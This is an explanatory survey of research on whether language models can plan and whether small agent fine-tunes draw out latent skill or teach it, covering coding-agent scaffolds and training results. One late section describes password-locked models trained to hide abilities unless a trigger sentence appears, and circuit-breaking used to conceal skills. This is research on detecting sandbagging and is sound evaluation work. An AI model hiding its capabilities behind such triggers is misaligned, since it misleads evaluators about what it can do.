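The ReAct study is part of a wider argument that language models can't plan. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, divide planning into two jobs. The first is knowing the available actions, their effects and the usual recipes. The second is assembling that knowledge into a sequence that works when carried out, even when steps interfere with each other. They argue that language models are good at the first job, and that many people who claim models can plan confuse it with the second. For example, a model's wedding plan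 may look complete because nobody tries to carry it out.

Kambhampati and colleagues drew their evidence mostly from formal puzzles, where a program can check every step. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. In Blocks World, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, GPT-4 solved about 35% of 600 problems without an example. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, it solved one. The disguise makes no difference to a conventional planning program, so the researchers suspected that the models were retrieving familiar plans. Asking GPT-4 to criticise its own answers did not help, and in problems like map colouring it made the results worse, because GPT-4 rejected correct answers it had already produced.

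They therefore proposed having the model suggest a plan, reliable outside checkers list its faults, and the model try again. With a checker called VAL, GPT-4's success in Blocks World rose to 82% within 15 rounds. It reached 70% in a delivery puzzle, but only about 10% in the disguised version of Blocks World, where the model seldom proposed anything close to a solution. The checker ensures that the plans the system accepts are correct, but the model still has to come up with them.

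Kambhampati and colleagues were also wary of people who prompt a model repeatedly until it gets the answer right. They compared this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues. They thought much of the enthusiasm for agents came from people confusing acting with planning, since a model that can call a tool can't necessarily work out which series of calls will achieve the goal.

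In some setups, the model does no planning. *SokoBench* (2026), which uses the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, includes one such setup. People write the rules of the game in a formal language, the model describes the particular puzzle in that language, and a conventional planner works out the moves. A solved puzzle therefore shows that the model can translate the puzzle into the formal language, but not that it can plan.

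Results from newer models contradict the strong claim that language models can't plan by themselves. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains from a planning competition. The Blocks World problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in the commonly used benchmark. The models had no tools, and the plan validator VAL checked only their finished plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems and GPT-5 solved 205, while the best conventional planner solved 234 within its limits of 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. GPT-3.5 solved none. When random strings replaced every name in the problems, Gemini still solved 231, but GPT-5 fell to 152.

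The prompt in these tests contained two worked examples from other domains. This resembles the condition in which every model failed in ALFWorld, although Corrêa and colleagues also gave the full rules of each puzzle and a checklist of common mistakes. Gemini recognised four of the eight domains despite the disguise, so known solution methods may have helped it there. Across the four it never recognised, it lost only seven problems in total.

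Gemini's lead over the best planner also depends on two domains with repetitive action patterns. In a domain about planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 problems to the planner's 31. Still, some of the models' plans had more than 200 steps, which is hard to explain as retrieval.

Kambhampati argued on theoretical grounds that a system that spends the same time on every token cannot be reasoning in a principled way. Newer models get around this by writing far more tokens before they answer. Gemini wrote more tokens on the disguised problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 improved probably because of its training on reasoning problems. Their results are therefore strong evidence that current models can plan, but much weaker evidence that they learned to from text prediction alone.

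### A million steps with the strategy in every prompt

The clearest case of a designer's plan comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In an earlier test, leading models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, then failed completely as the number grew.

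Meyerson and colleagues used a fresh call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, for each move. Each prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position and a complete strategy: if the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that does not involve it. The model returned one move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next prompt.

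For each move, the scaffold sampled answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these tended to come from confused reasoning. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right one gets *k* votes ahead first is *p*<sup>*k*</sup> / (*p*<sup>*k*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>). Without voting, a model that errs once in a thousand moves would almost certainly make a mistake within ten thousand. Requiring a three-vote lead cuts its chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion and gives it roughly a 99.9% chance of completing the whole puzzle.

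The calculation assumes that wrong answers are independent, and they mostly were. In two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model got no move wrong both times. But one move in the full run needed 18 votes. In two wrong answers, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and put disk 13 on top of disk 2. The correct move still won the vote, and the system finished the puzzle without an error.

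Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution, not insight. They chose the size of each step in advance and gave the models the strategy. They add that language models most often suggest this same strategy when the prompt leaves it out, so the models probably already knew it. But knowing the strategy did not enable a model to apply it a million times. The scaffold made that possible by clearing the history and using votes to correct mistakes.

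A smaller experiment in the same paper left more of the planning to the model. To multiply large numbers, gpt-4.1-mini repeatedly proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and recombine the answers, and other calls to the same model voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of the six-digit ones, well above what a single call achieved. The designers still required two-way splits and limited their depth, and multiplication has well-known methods, so this is only a modest example of a model organising its own work.

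### Scaffolds that leave the plan to the model

Coding agents are better evidence against the objection, because some of their scaffolds contain very little that could be a plan. The standard example is mini-SWE-agent. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes it as little more than the basic agent loop, with a shell as the only tool. According to the project's own description, *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, the agent has about 100 lines of code and scores more than 74% on SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers of SWE-bench use it to compare models because it adds no special structure.

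Those 100 lines don't specify which file contains a particular fault or what to do when a repair breaks something else. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 65% of the issues using this scaffold, while Anthropic reported 70% using its own unpublished scaffold. The gap is within the variation that Liu and Han found between repeated runs of one setup. If human planning in the scaffold were responsible for most of the success, removing nearly all of it should have lowered the score much more.

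Other scaffolds, such as Starace's plan-first scaffold, require a plan but leave its content to the model. Claude Opus 4.7 did much better in Starace's scaffold than in a plain loop with different tools. The designer's decision to have the model plan before acting may be valuable, but the model worked out what each question required.

A model can also write parts of the scaffold. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) starts with a simple scaffold and lets the model build its own tools while it works on an issue, such as a script that searches the code in a way the shell does not. Its designers supply instructions, examples of tools and a reminder after each step to consider whether a new tool would help, but they do not prescribe a workflow. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, goes further by repeatedly rewriting its own code, testing each new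 version on coding benchmarks and keeping an archive of improved versions.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes such an agent as a pair (*θ*, *Σ*), where *θ* is the model's weights and *Σ* is the scaffold. If *θ* stays fixed while the agent rewrites *Σ*, a better scaffold in a later generation is partly the model's own work. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, though, people chose the benchmarks used to judge which rewrites are improvements. These benchmarks closely resemble the outside checker in Kambhampati's proposal, and much of the improvement may come from using them to discard bad rewrites.

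In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez (2026) suggests that such rewriting could let a frozen model reach solutions that extra attempts in a fixed scaffold would not. He proposes an experiment to test this but has not run it.

### A test for any scaffold result

To judge a particular result, a reader can ask which of these the model supplied: the subgoals, their order, the decision to stop and the error checks. The prompt should be examined as closely as the code, since a worked example or a recommended routine can contain most of a plan. The task description matters too, because if the user's report on the refund bug names the faulty function, the user has already done part of the search.

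The table applies the test to the million-step puzzle and to an attempt at the refund bug in mini-SWE-agent.

| | Million-step puzzle | Refund bug in mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoals | The designers made each disk move a separate task | The model decides what to look for and what to change |
| Order | The designers' strategy determines every move | The model chooses each command, within any general routine the prompt recommends |
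| Stopping rule | The designers' program stops after a known number of moves | The model declares the work finished, unless it reaches a limit |
| Error checks | The designers' program filters and counts the model's answers | The model decides what to run; the shell reports errors, and programmers wrote the existing tests |

In the puzzle, all the model did was correctly apply a stated rule to a stated position. The result is impressive engineering, and it shows that a weak model can be part of a very reliable system, but it gives almost no reason to think the model could plan a long task.

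The coding attempt is different because the model supplies most of the plan and has to work from the results of its own earlier steps. If the repair passes, the model has shown task completion, the strongest of the three kinds of competence, at least for a job of this size. But the environment still contributes to the success. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that many successful agents work in environments that reveal errors and where errors do little damage. A shell is one of these, since a broken program prints an error message and the model can usually undo a bad edit. A model that repairs software well might do much worse at a task where mistakes are hard to detect or impossible to undo.

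When it is unclear which contribution deserves credit, an experimenter can remove one and run the task again, as Verma and colleagues did with the examples in ReAct's prompt. In the puzzle, deleting the strategy might make little difference, since models tend to propose it anyway, but deleting the vote would almost certainly make the run fail. For the refund bug, the experimenter could delete the project's tests and see whether the model writes its own.

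Such experiments don't show where the model's own contribution came from. In 2024, developers built elaborate scaffolds around models whose training had mostly prepared them for chat. By 2025, companies were training models specifically to work as coding agents, and 100 lines of scaffold were enough. That training may have taught the models some of the planning that designers used to write into prompts.

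## How much changes after training on a few hundred or thousand trajectories?

Companies publish little about how they train their models to be coding agents. Academic groups have published much smaller versions of this training, mostly using Qwen, Alibaba's family of freely available models. Their scores from before and after training show how much a model's performance can change with a few hundred records of an agent at work.

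### How an agent fine-tune works

The researchers first collect tasks whose results a program can check. For the refund bug, they would need the spending program, the user's report and tests that fail until someone fixes the bug. A stronger model, called the *teacher*, attempts each task in a scaffold, often several times. The researchers then run the tests and usually keep only the trajectories that pass, which is called rejection sampling.

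A weaker model, the *student*, trains on the trajectories that remain. Each is one long text in which the agent's tokens alternate with the environment's. If the teacher searched for "refund" and the shell returned three lines, the student should learn to write the search command. It need not learn to write the three lines, because the shell will supply them. The usual practice is therefore to mask the environment's tokens, so that the student reads them but gets no score for predicting them. For a trajectory with tokens *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on, training adjusts the student's weights *θ* to lower

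*L*(*θ*) = −Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *m*<sub>*t*</sub> log *p*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*t*−1</sub>),

where *m*<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 if the agent wrote token *t* and 0 if the environment did, and *p*<sub>*θ*</sub> is the probability the student gives to that token.

During this training, the student reads a history that the teacher produced and is scored one token at a time, as in pretraining. It takes no actions of its own. Researchers use the outcome of the whole task only to decide which trajectories to keep. If the student then completes more long tasks, it has improved without receiving a reward for finishing one.

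Two early examples from 2023 are *FireAct*, by Chen, Shu and colleagues, and *AgentTuning*, by Zeng, Liu and colleagues. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, credit this line of work with showing that a stronger model's trajectories can improve a weaker model. *AgentTuning* used 1,866 trajectories from six tasks to try to improve general agent ability. *AgentBank* (2024), which used a much larger collection, found that such a small set did little for general agent skill in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The later results on software are more impressive but cover only one kind of work.

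### Five hundred trajectories of software repair

Pan and colleagues built SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 real tasks from 11 Python projects that do not appear in SWE-bench. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted the tasks in OpenHands, a general scaffold that gave them a shell and a file editor. This produced 491 successful trajectories, with an average of about 19 turns and 18,600 tokens. The researchers could have collected more, but their computing budget ran out. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 Coder on the trajectories and tested them in the same scaffold. The models resolved the following percentages of issues in SWE-bench Verified:

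| Model size (parameters) | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.8 | 10.6 | 8.8 |
| 14 billion | 4.0 | 16.4 | 12.4 |
| 32 billion | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

The starting models, which the paper calls pretrained, were "Instruct" versions that had already gone through post-training, so the 7% is not the score of a model that had only been pretrained.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, produced tasks more cheaply by planting faults in 128 working projects instead of searching for real ones. They kept the faults that broke at least one test, which gave them about 50,000 tasks. They started from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which resolved about 7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. It resolved 28.2% after training on 500 trajectories and 40.2% after training on 5,016.

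The first 500 trajectories therefore accounted for about 21 of the 33 points gained. They added more than four points per hundred trajectories, while the rest added about a quarter of a point per hundred. However, the two training sets differed in more than size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o produced the smaller set, while the larger one came mostly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger model. Yang and colleagues also filled out the larger set with the kinds of planted fault that had worked best in earlier trials. These changes probably helped, so the increase in size alone may have added less than the remaining 12 points.

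The two studies are not directly comparable either, even though both trained the same model on about 500 trajectories. GPT-4o produced 424 of the 491 trajectories in SWE-Gym, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced at least 411 of the 500 in SWE-smith. The scaffolds also differed. SWE-smith used SWE-agent with a prompt that recommends finding the relevant code, writing a script that reproduces the error, editing the code, rerunning the script and considering unusual cases. This routine was in both the student model's prompt and its training data, so the model did not have to work it out alone.

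These training sets are tiny compared with pretraining data. The 491 trajectories contain about 9.1 million tokens, and the student went through them at most five times, for a total of at most about 46 million. If pretraining covered ten trillion tokens, which is the right order of magnitude for a recent model, the fine-tune added at most about one token for every 220,000. For SWE-smith, the limits on trajectory length and number of passes imply a total below 500 million, or less than one token for every 20,000. If the environment's output was masked, the models were trained to predict even fewer tokens.

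The training sets are fairly large by human standards. At Barak and Edelman's rate of two million tokens per worker per year, one pass through the 491 trajectories would equal more than four years of work.

### What the students did differently

Part of the improvement came from models repeating themselves less and working longer. Before training, the largest model in Pan and colleagues' study, with 32 billion parameters, repeated the same action three times in a row in 29.4% of its attempts on SWE-bench Verified. After training, it did so in 23.8%, and its average attempt grew from about 25 turns to 32. The smallest model's looping rate fell much more, from 39.6% to 21.0%. But fewer loops can't explain all of the largest model's gain, because its looping rate fell by less than six percentage points while its success rate rose by almost 14.

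An experiment with a more restrictive scaffold gives better evidence about what the model lacked before fine-tuning. Moatless Tools leads a model through predefined stages, so the model has much less to plan. In this scaffold, the 32-billion-parameter model resolved 19% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300, without fine-tuning. In OpenHands, where it had to organise the work itself, it resolved 3%, and training on the 491 trajectories raised that to 15.3%. The model could therefore already write many of the necessary repairs if a program told it what to do at each stage. In OpenHands, fine-tuning seems to have supplied some of the organisation that Moatless Tools provides. This suggests that the pretrained model could already choose a fair number of the steps but was much weaker at completing the task alone.

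Pan and colleagues also tried training the model on its own successes. They added 868 successful trajectories from the fine-tuned model to the original 491, then trained the model on the mixture, starting from its state before fine-tuning. It scored 8.7% on SWE-bench Lite, compared with 15.3% after training on the teachers' trajectories alone. In Moatless Tools, two rounds of self-training raised the large model's score only from 19.0% to 19.7%. The researchers think a better training method or a stronger starting model might improve the results. Too many easy tasks in the training data may also have limited the scores, because a model's own successes tend to come from easy tasks, and Yang and colleagues found that repeated easy examples lower performance. Still, the result counts against the idea that any set of successful trajectories is enough to bring out the skill.

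Student models can also copy a particular habit from a few hundred examples. Yang and colleagues trained two otherwise identical copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different sets of 259 trajectories. In one set, the task descriptions looked like ordinary bug reports, and the teacher usually began by writing a script to reproduce the bug. In the other, the descriptions included a failing test, so the teacher could skip that step. On the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, the first student tried to reproduce the bug 379 times and the second only 127 times. But the habit made little difference to how many issues they resolved (7.7% and 7.3%).

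The larger SWE-smith student still had trouble with long attempts. More than a quarter of its trajectories contained at least ten similar actions in a row, usually opening one part of a file after another, compared with less than 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Just over half of its failures ended at a step or cost limit. Yang and colleagues reduced the repeated actions by changing the scaffold to interrupt them, but the student then resolved slightly fewer issues. The repetition may therefore be a symptom of the model's inability to work out how to proceed. When the student ended an attempt itself, its solution was correct 60% of the time, close to Claude's 63%. It also resolved 31 issues that took 40 steps or more.

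Little of the improvement carried over to languages other than Python. On 300 issues in nine such languages, the student resolved 8.4%, compared with 6.5% before training and 43% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. We would expect a larger gain if training had brought out a general ability to manage long repairs. But from a small sample of attempts, Yang and colleagues suspected that the student had become better at working over many turns but now wrote code that looked too much like Python. If so, the worse code may have hidden a real improvement in managing long repairs.

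### A longer curve from cheaper data

Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, reduced the cost much further by dropping the tests. They gave a teacher model a random function from a project and told it that a certain type of problem was nearby, without giving details. The teacher changed the code and described the change. In a second attempt, it saw only the description and tried to reproduce the change. They measured agreement as *r* = |*P*<sub>2</sub> ∩ *P*<sub>1</sub>| / |*P*<sub>1</sub>|, the share of changed lines in the first attempt, *P*<sub>1</sub>, that reappeared in the second, *P*<sub>2</sub>. The method works on any project, even one without tests.

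They put the cost of beating earlier fully open agents at about $2,000, including data and training. By their estimate, reaching the same performance with SWE-smith's method would cost 57 times as much, and with a reinforcement learning system called SkyRL 26 times as much. The student was Qwen 3-32B, a newer model that started from a much higher score. The table gives its results on SWE-bench Verified with different amounts of training:

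| Trajectories | Teacher | Issues resolved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 24.4 |
| 3,000 | GLM-4.5-Air | 40.6 |
| 7,400 | GLM-4.5-Air | 43.9 |
| 16,000 | GLM-4.6 | 47.1 |
| 25,224 | GLM-4.6 | 49.5 |

The first 3,000 trajectories, 12% of the largest set, produced about 65% of the gain. The rows mix two teachers, and some use first attempts while others use second attempts, but Shen and colleagues found that the two teachers gave similar results until the sets became large. Within their own series, performance closely followed a power law, with a mean prediction error of 0.4 points. Under such a law, each further gain of equal size requires many more trajectories than the last.

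The quality of the repairs in the training data seemed to matter little. With up to 7,400 trajectories, students that learned from second attempts sharing no lines with the first (*r* = 0) did about as well as students that learned from perfect matches. Shen and colleagues suggest that even a wrong repair can teach a model how to turn an intention into a change in the code. This would make sense if the student already knew a good deal about correct code and mainly needed to learn how to work. But the difference was close to statistically significant (*p* = 0.066), and a second attempt that shares no lines with the first may still be good. In Yang and colleagues' data, by contrast, successful trajectories made better training material than a random selection.

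The teacher's written reasoning, by contrast, mattered a great deal. A student trained on 4,200 complete trajectories resolved 41% of issues, while one trained on only the tool calls from those trajectories resolved 23%, slightly less than the untrained model. So practice with the command format alone doesn't explain the gain. But the comparison doesn't prove that the reasoning taught the student something new, because training on tool calls alone may also have discouraged it from using reasoning it could already do. The 23% also comes from a single run.

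The same paper shows that the gain depends heavily on how well the data suit the student. SWE-smith's trajectories, which had greatly improved Qwen 2.5, raised Qwen 3-32B only to about 25%, barely above its starting score. The same number of SERA trajectories from the same teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raised it to 30%, and 3,000 from GLM-4.5-Air raised it to almost 41%. GLM-4.5-Air and Claude 3.7 Sonnet score similarly as agents, but GLM's reasoning is visible and more detailed. Perhaps Qwen 3 had already learned most of what the SWE-smith trajectories could teach. The number of trajectories is a poor guide to the gain unless the teacher and student stay the same.

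These differences are larger than the variation between runs. Across 78 conditions with three runs each, Shen and colleagues found that the standard deviation between runs was usually about 1.2 points and never more than 3. A gain of 15 points is far outside that range, but many published gains of one to three points are not.

Some of what SERA's students learned was specific to one codebase or scaffold. A student trained on 8,000 trajectories from Django, a web framework that supplies almost half the issues in SWE-bench Verified, resolved 52.2% of the Django issues, about the same as its teacher. A student trained on 10,000 general trajectories resolved 45.6%. None of the Django trajectories contained the test issues or their solutions, so the higher score presumably came from familiarity with the project's code. That familiarity is new knowledge, or at least much fresher knowledge, so a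 fine-tune of this size can teach a model something as well as bring out what it could already do. The students were also sensitive to the scaffold. When Shen and colleagues connected their model to Claude Code, small differences in the format of tool results could make it check the same finished edit repeatedly.

### Seventy-eight samples

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the smallest of these training sets. Four PhD students worked with GPT-5 on 78 software development and research requests, continuing each one until it succeeded. Sixty of the requests came from real work, and GPT-5 wrote the other 18 from code changes on GitHub. The trajectories averaged 42,400 tokens, so the whole set contains about 3.3 million. Training on it raised GLM-4.5's average score on the AgencyBench benchmark from 45.1% to 73.5%. Training the same model on 10,000 trajectories from another collection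 raised it only to 47.8%.

Fine-tuning GLM-4.5 on 78 trajectories is weak evidence about what text prediction teaches. The model has 355 billion parameters, and its developers had already trained it for reasoning, coding and work as an agent, so the fine-tuning refined an existing agent.

The benchmark is also very close to the training data. AgencyBench has only ten tasks, each with several parts, such as building a board game and then adding increasingly strong computer opponents. All 15 people credited with AgencyBench are also listed as authors on *LIMI*, and the team collected its trajectories in its own command-line tool, which the evaluation also used. The average of seven other test scores, from customer service to scientific programming, rose by only about 3.4 points. The paper reports a much larger gain in its overall average, but that average includes AgencyBench. Without the command-line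 tool, the average on the other tests was 50.0%, compared with 48.7% before training. The 78 samples seem to have made the model much better at a particular style of work with a particular tool, and a little better at other tasks.

### Can a flawed benchmark measure the gain?

Apart from LIMI, most of these results depend on SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said it had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. They also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

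The faulty tests have a limited effect on a comparison of one model before and after training. They reject the same correct solutions both times, so they are more likely to hide part of an improvement than to create one. They also matter most near the top of the scale, where a model can't score much above 84% without passing tests that require something other than a correct solution. The students discussed here all scored well below 84%.

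Leaked problems are harder to dismiss as an explanation. A student already had any memorized fixes before it was fine-tuned on other projects, so memory alone can't explain why its score rises afterward. But fine-tuning may help it use that memory. A model that gets stuck in a loop never reaches the file where it could enter a remembered fix, and fine-tuning can get it there. Part of the gain could then come from better access to known answers, which would be a kind of latent knowledge but not the ability to plan a new repair. The audit found leaks in leading models, but its results don't show how many fixes the Qwen models remembered.

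The before-and-after scores are therefore good evidence that small fine-tunes make these models better at resolving this set of issues, but they are much less reliable as estimates of how many unfamiliar faults the models could repair.

### Why a steep start does not settle the matter

The early part of the curve is easy to explain if much of the competence was latent. A model could not learn to read Python, interpret error messages and understand large projects from 491 examples without a great deal of earlier knowledge. Barak and Edelman's doubts about late training also support this explanation, as does the finding that harder training tasks were not clearly better. Yang and colleagues trained student models on four sets of 500 trajectories with increasing difficulty, and the models scored 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2%. If they had been learning to solve hard problems, one might expect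 the harder sets to help more.

But new learning often produces the same curve. A beginner usually corrects the most common mistakes first, which brings the largest gains, and needs many more examples to correct the rare ones. A short rule can also be new to a model and still easy to learn. A model that has never had a reason to rerun the tests after a change might pick up that habit from a few dozen trajectories. The student's use of reproduction scripts after only 259 trajectories shows that training can shape a habit quickly, but it doesn't show whether the model already had the habit.

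As with METR's GPT-4 results, a modest improvement at each step could produce a large jump in completed tasks. If a repair takes 20 steps and any mistake makes it fail, SWE-smith's scores of 7%, 28% and 40% correspond to mistakes at about 13%, 6% and 4.5% of steps. The first 500 trajectories would have removed roughly half of the mistakes, and the next 4,500 about a quarter of those that remained. The early gain is still larger by this measure, but it looks more like the correction of common errors than the sudden appearance of a hidden ability.

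The larger models' bigger gains are equally ambiguous. In SWE-Gym, training on the same 491 trajectories raised the smallest model's score by 8.8 points and the largest's by 13.6. A larger model may have had more latent skill for training to bring out, or it may learn more from each example. To separate these explanations, researchers need to compare what a model could do under favourable conditions before training with what it does afterwards.

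## Does such training reveal a skill or teach one?

Researchers have tried to tell whether training reveals a skill or teaches one in four ways. Some hide a skill in a model and measure how much training is needed to bring it back. Others limit how much a fine-tune can add, or give the untrained model many attempts at each task to see whether it sometimes succeeds. Still others train a model with one set of action names and then change the names. Much of this work used questions that need a single answer, so applying the results to agents takes some care.

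All these tests need a standard for what counts as already having a skill. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model has a capability if it performs well when given some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. To test whether a model can translate French words, for example, a prompt may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French dictionary. By that standard, the solved chores in ReAct's ALFWorld prompts look a good deal like the dictionary. Latent competence is broader because it also covers skills that a little training brings out but no known prompt does.

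### Hiding a skill behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide skills, so they knew in advance what a successful method should recover. In the coding experiment, they trained a Deepseek model with 7 billion parameters to give good solutions when the prompt contained a password, the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" When the password was missing or wrong, the model learned to imitate Pythia-1B, a much smaller and weaker model. The researchers then tried to restore the skill by fine-tuning the model without the password. They did the same with mathematics problems, explanations of faults in code, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions.

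On the tasks with long answers, repeated training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. Training on one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, even when each area had its own password.

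Poor demonstrations worked less well. Training on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama's own level but often left them far below what they could do with the password, however many answers they trained on. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers without demonstrations, recovered most of the skill in coding and code explanation. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model's imitation of Pythia-1B produced too few correct answers to reward. It did not work when the researchers had trained the locked model to produce random text. Training on outcomes needs some successes to start from, which is a version of the problem that Barak and Edelman raised about long tasks.

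*The Elicitation Game* (2025) also hid models' skills, but used a stronger method called circuit-breaking, which trains a model to disrupt the internal activity behind particular answers. On multiple-choice questions, a suitable prompt could still recover the skill, but steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, could not. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered it. Failed prompting is therefore weak evidence that a skill is missing. For example, METR's 5% success rate with GPT-4 base is compatible with a good deal of hidden skill.

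The main weakness of these experiments is that the hidden skill was already fully working. The Deepseek model had practised writing complete good solutions and only had to learn to write them without the password. A pretrained model that has never carried out a repair over twenty turns has no such practised skill to restore. It may have most of the component skills, such as reading error messages and knowing what a sensible programmer does next, but it has not yet had to use them together. Greenblatt and colleagues expect that naturally hidden skills may be less prominent in a model and may take more data to bring out.

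Their own results also suggest that the locks were fragile. In two of the four tasks, even training on the weak model's bad answers slightly improved the locked model. They therefore built small models that learned a skill and its lock together, instead of adding the lock later. These models had to apply chains of simple functions to a row of numbers. Unlocking them took two to four times as much data, which is still not much, but this was a toy task.

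Fast learning alone doesn't prove that a model already had the skill, since it can learn a short new habit just as quickly. The shape of the learning curve is more informative. The password-locked models got close to their ceiling almost at once and then stopped improving. SWE-smith's student model was still improving well after its first 500 trajectories, though perhaps partly because its later training data were better. If fine-tuning had only unlocked a finished ability to repair software, the student's curve should have flattened much earlier.

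### Limiting how much training can add

Another way to rule out teaching is to train so few parameters that they can store very little new information. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) describes training a small number of randomly chosen parameters in a model while freezing the rest. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

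A set of 100 parameters can hardly store a new skill. If each parameter takes up 32 bits, together they hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, which is enough for about 70 words of plain English. In practice they hold much less, because most settings of a parameter make no useful difference. Nobody could explain how to answer science questions in 70 words, but a few numbers could switch the model to abilities it already has. This is more striking because the researchers chose the parameters at random instead of searching for ones that happened to control the task.

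The argument is weaker for the 95% result, because ten thousand parameters can hold 40,000 bytes, or several thousand words, which is enough for a short manual. The argument also works better for knowledge than for habits. Training a small number of parameters could not teach a model Python, but it might teach a habit that determines whether the model finishes a repair or abandons it. The instruction "After every change, run the tests again" takes up fewer than 40 bytes. Success with so little training can therefore show that a model already had the knowledge a task requires, but not that it already had the routine for using that knowledge.

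A related measure counts how much a model takes in from the training data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, start from the loss ℓ on each training answer. The loss can be read as the number of bits needed to tell the model the right answer, given what it already predicts. A surprising answer costs many bits and an expected one few. During the first pass through *n* examples, they record the loss on each example just before the model trains on it, and add these up. They then subtract what *n* new examples would cost the finished model:

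EDL = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ℓ(*θ*<sub>*i*−1</sub>; *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *y*<sub>*i*</sub>) − *n* · *L*<sub>test</sub>(*θ*\*),

where *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is a question, *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is its answer, *θ*<sub>*i*−1</sub> is the model just before it trains on that example, and *L*<sub>test</sub>(*θ*\*) is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The result, the excess description length, estimates how much generally useful information the model has absorbed.

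Suppose that two models both start with a loss of 10 bits per answer and reach 2 bits after 100 examples. One falls to 2 bits after a single example, so its excess loss above that final level, summed over the examples, is 8 bits. The other improves steadily, and its excess is about 400 bits. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the second needed about 50 times as much information. This suggests that the first model already had the skill and the second learned it during training.

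One example can be enough if the model only needs to know which of its skills to use. As Donoway and colleagues point out, a model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reasonably answer "4" or "a simple addition problem". The model can already add, and a single example shows it which kind of answer the user wants.

They also describe an experiment in which they first taught models a skill, such as multiplication, in one form. Learning a task that depended on that skill then required 10 to 100 times less information. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers controlled what the models had already learned. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports a similar pattern in several model families, where bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. The tasks it lists are arithmetic, reading comprehension, science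 questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning, none of which is a long job with tools. The abstract of the parameter study likewise claims results across "task formats and domains" and for reasoning models, but does not mention agents.

Formatting is a particular problem when applying the measure to agents. A model usually learns the answer format quickly, and Donoway and colleagues show that this can make early training resemble elicitation, even if the model then has to learn the skill itself from scratch. They recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, but a bug-fixing trajectory has no such part, because a single command reflects both the format the student has learned and its choice of what to do next.

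Two other studies come closer to agents. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that training on only 29 examples of another model's reasoning greatly improved the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, while the 1.5- and 7-billion versions gained little or got worse. The large model also improved when the researchers trained only a small add-on to its weights, with 0.03% as many parameters as the full model. This suggests that larger students don't gain more from the same trajectories simply because they have more parameters to train. If they did, training only the add-on should have removed most of the advantage. However, the tasks were mathematical and logical, and 0.03% of 32 billion is still almost ten million parameters, enough for the model to have learned a lot that was new.

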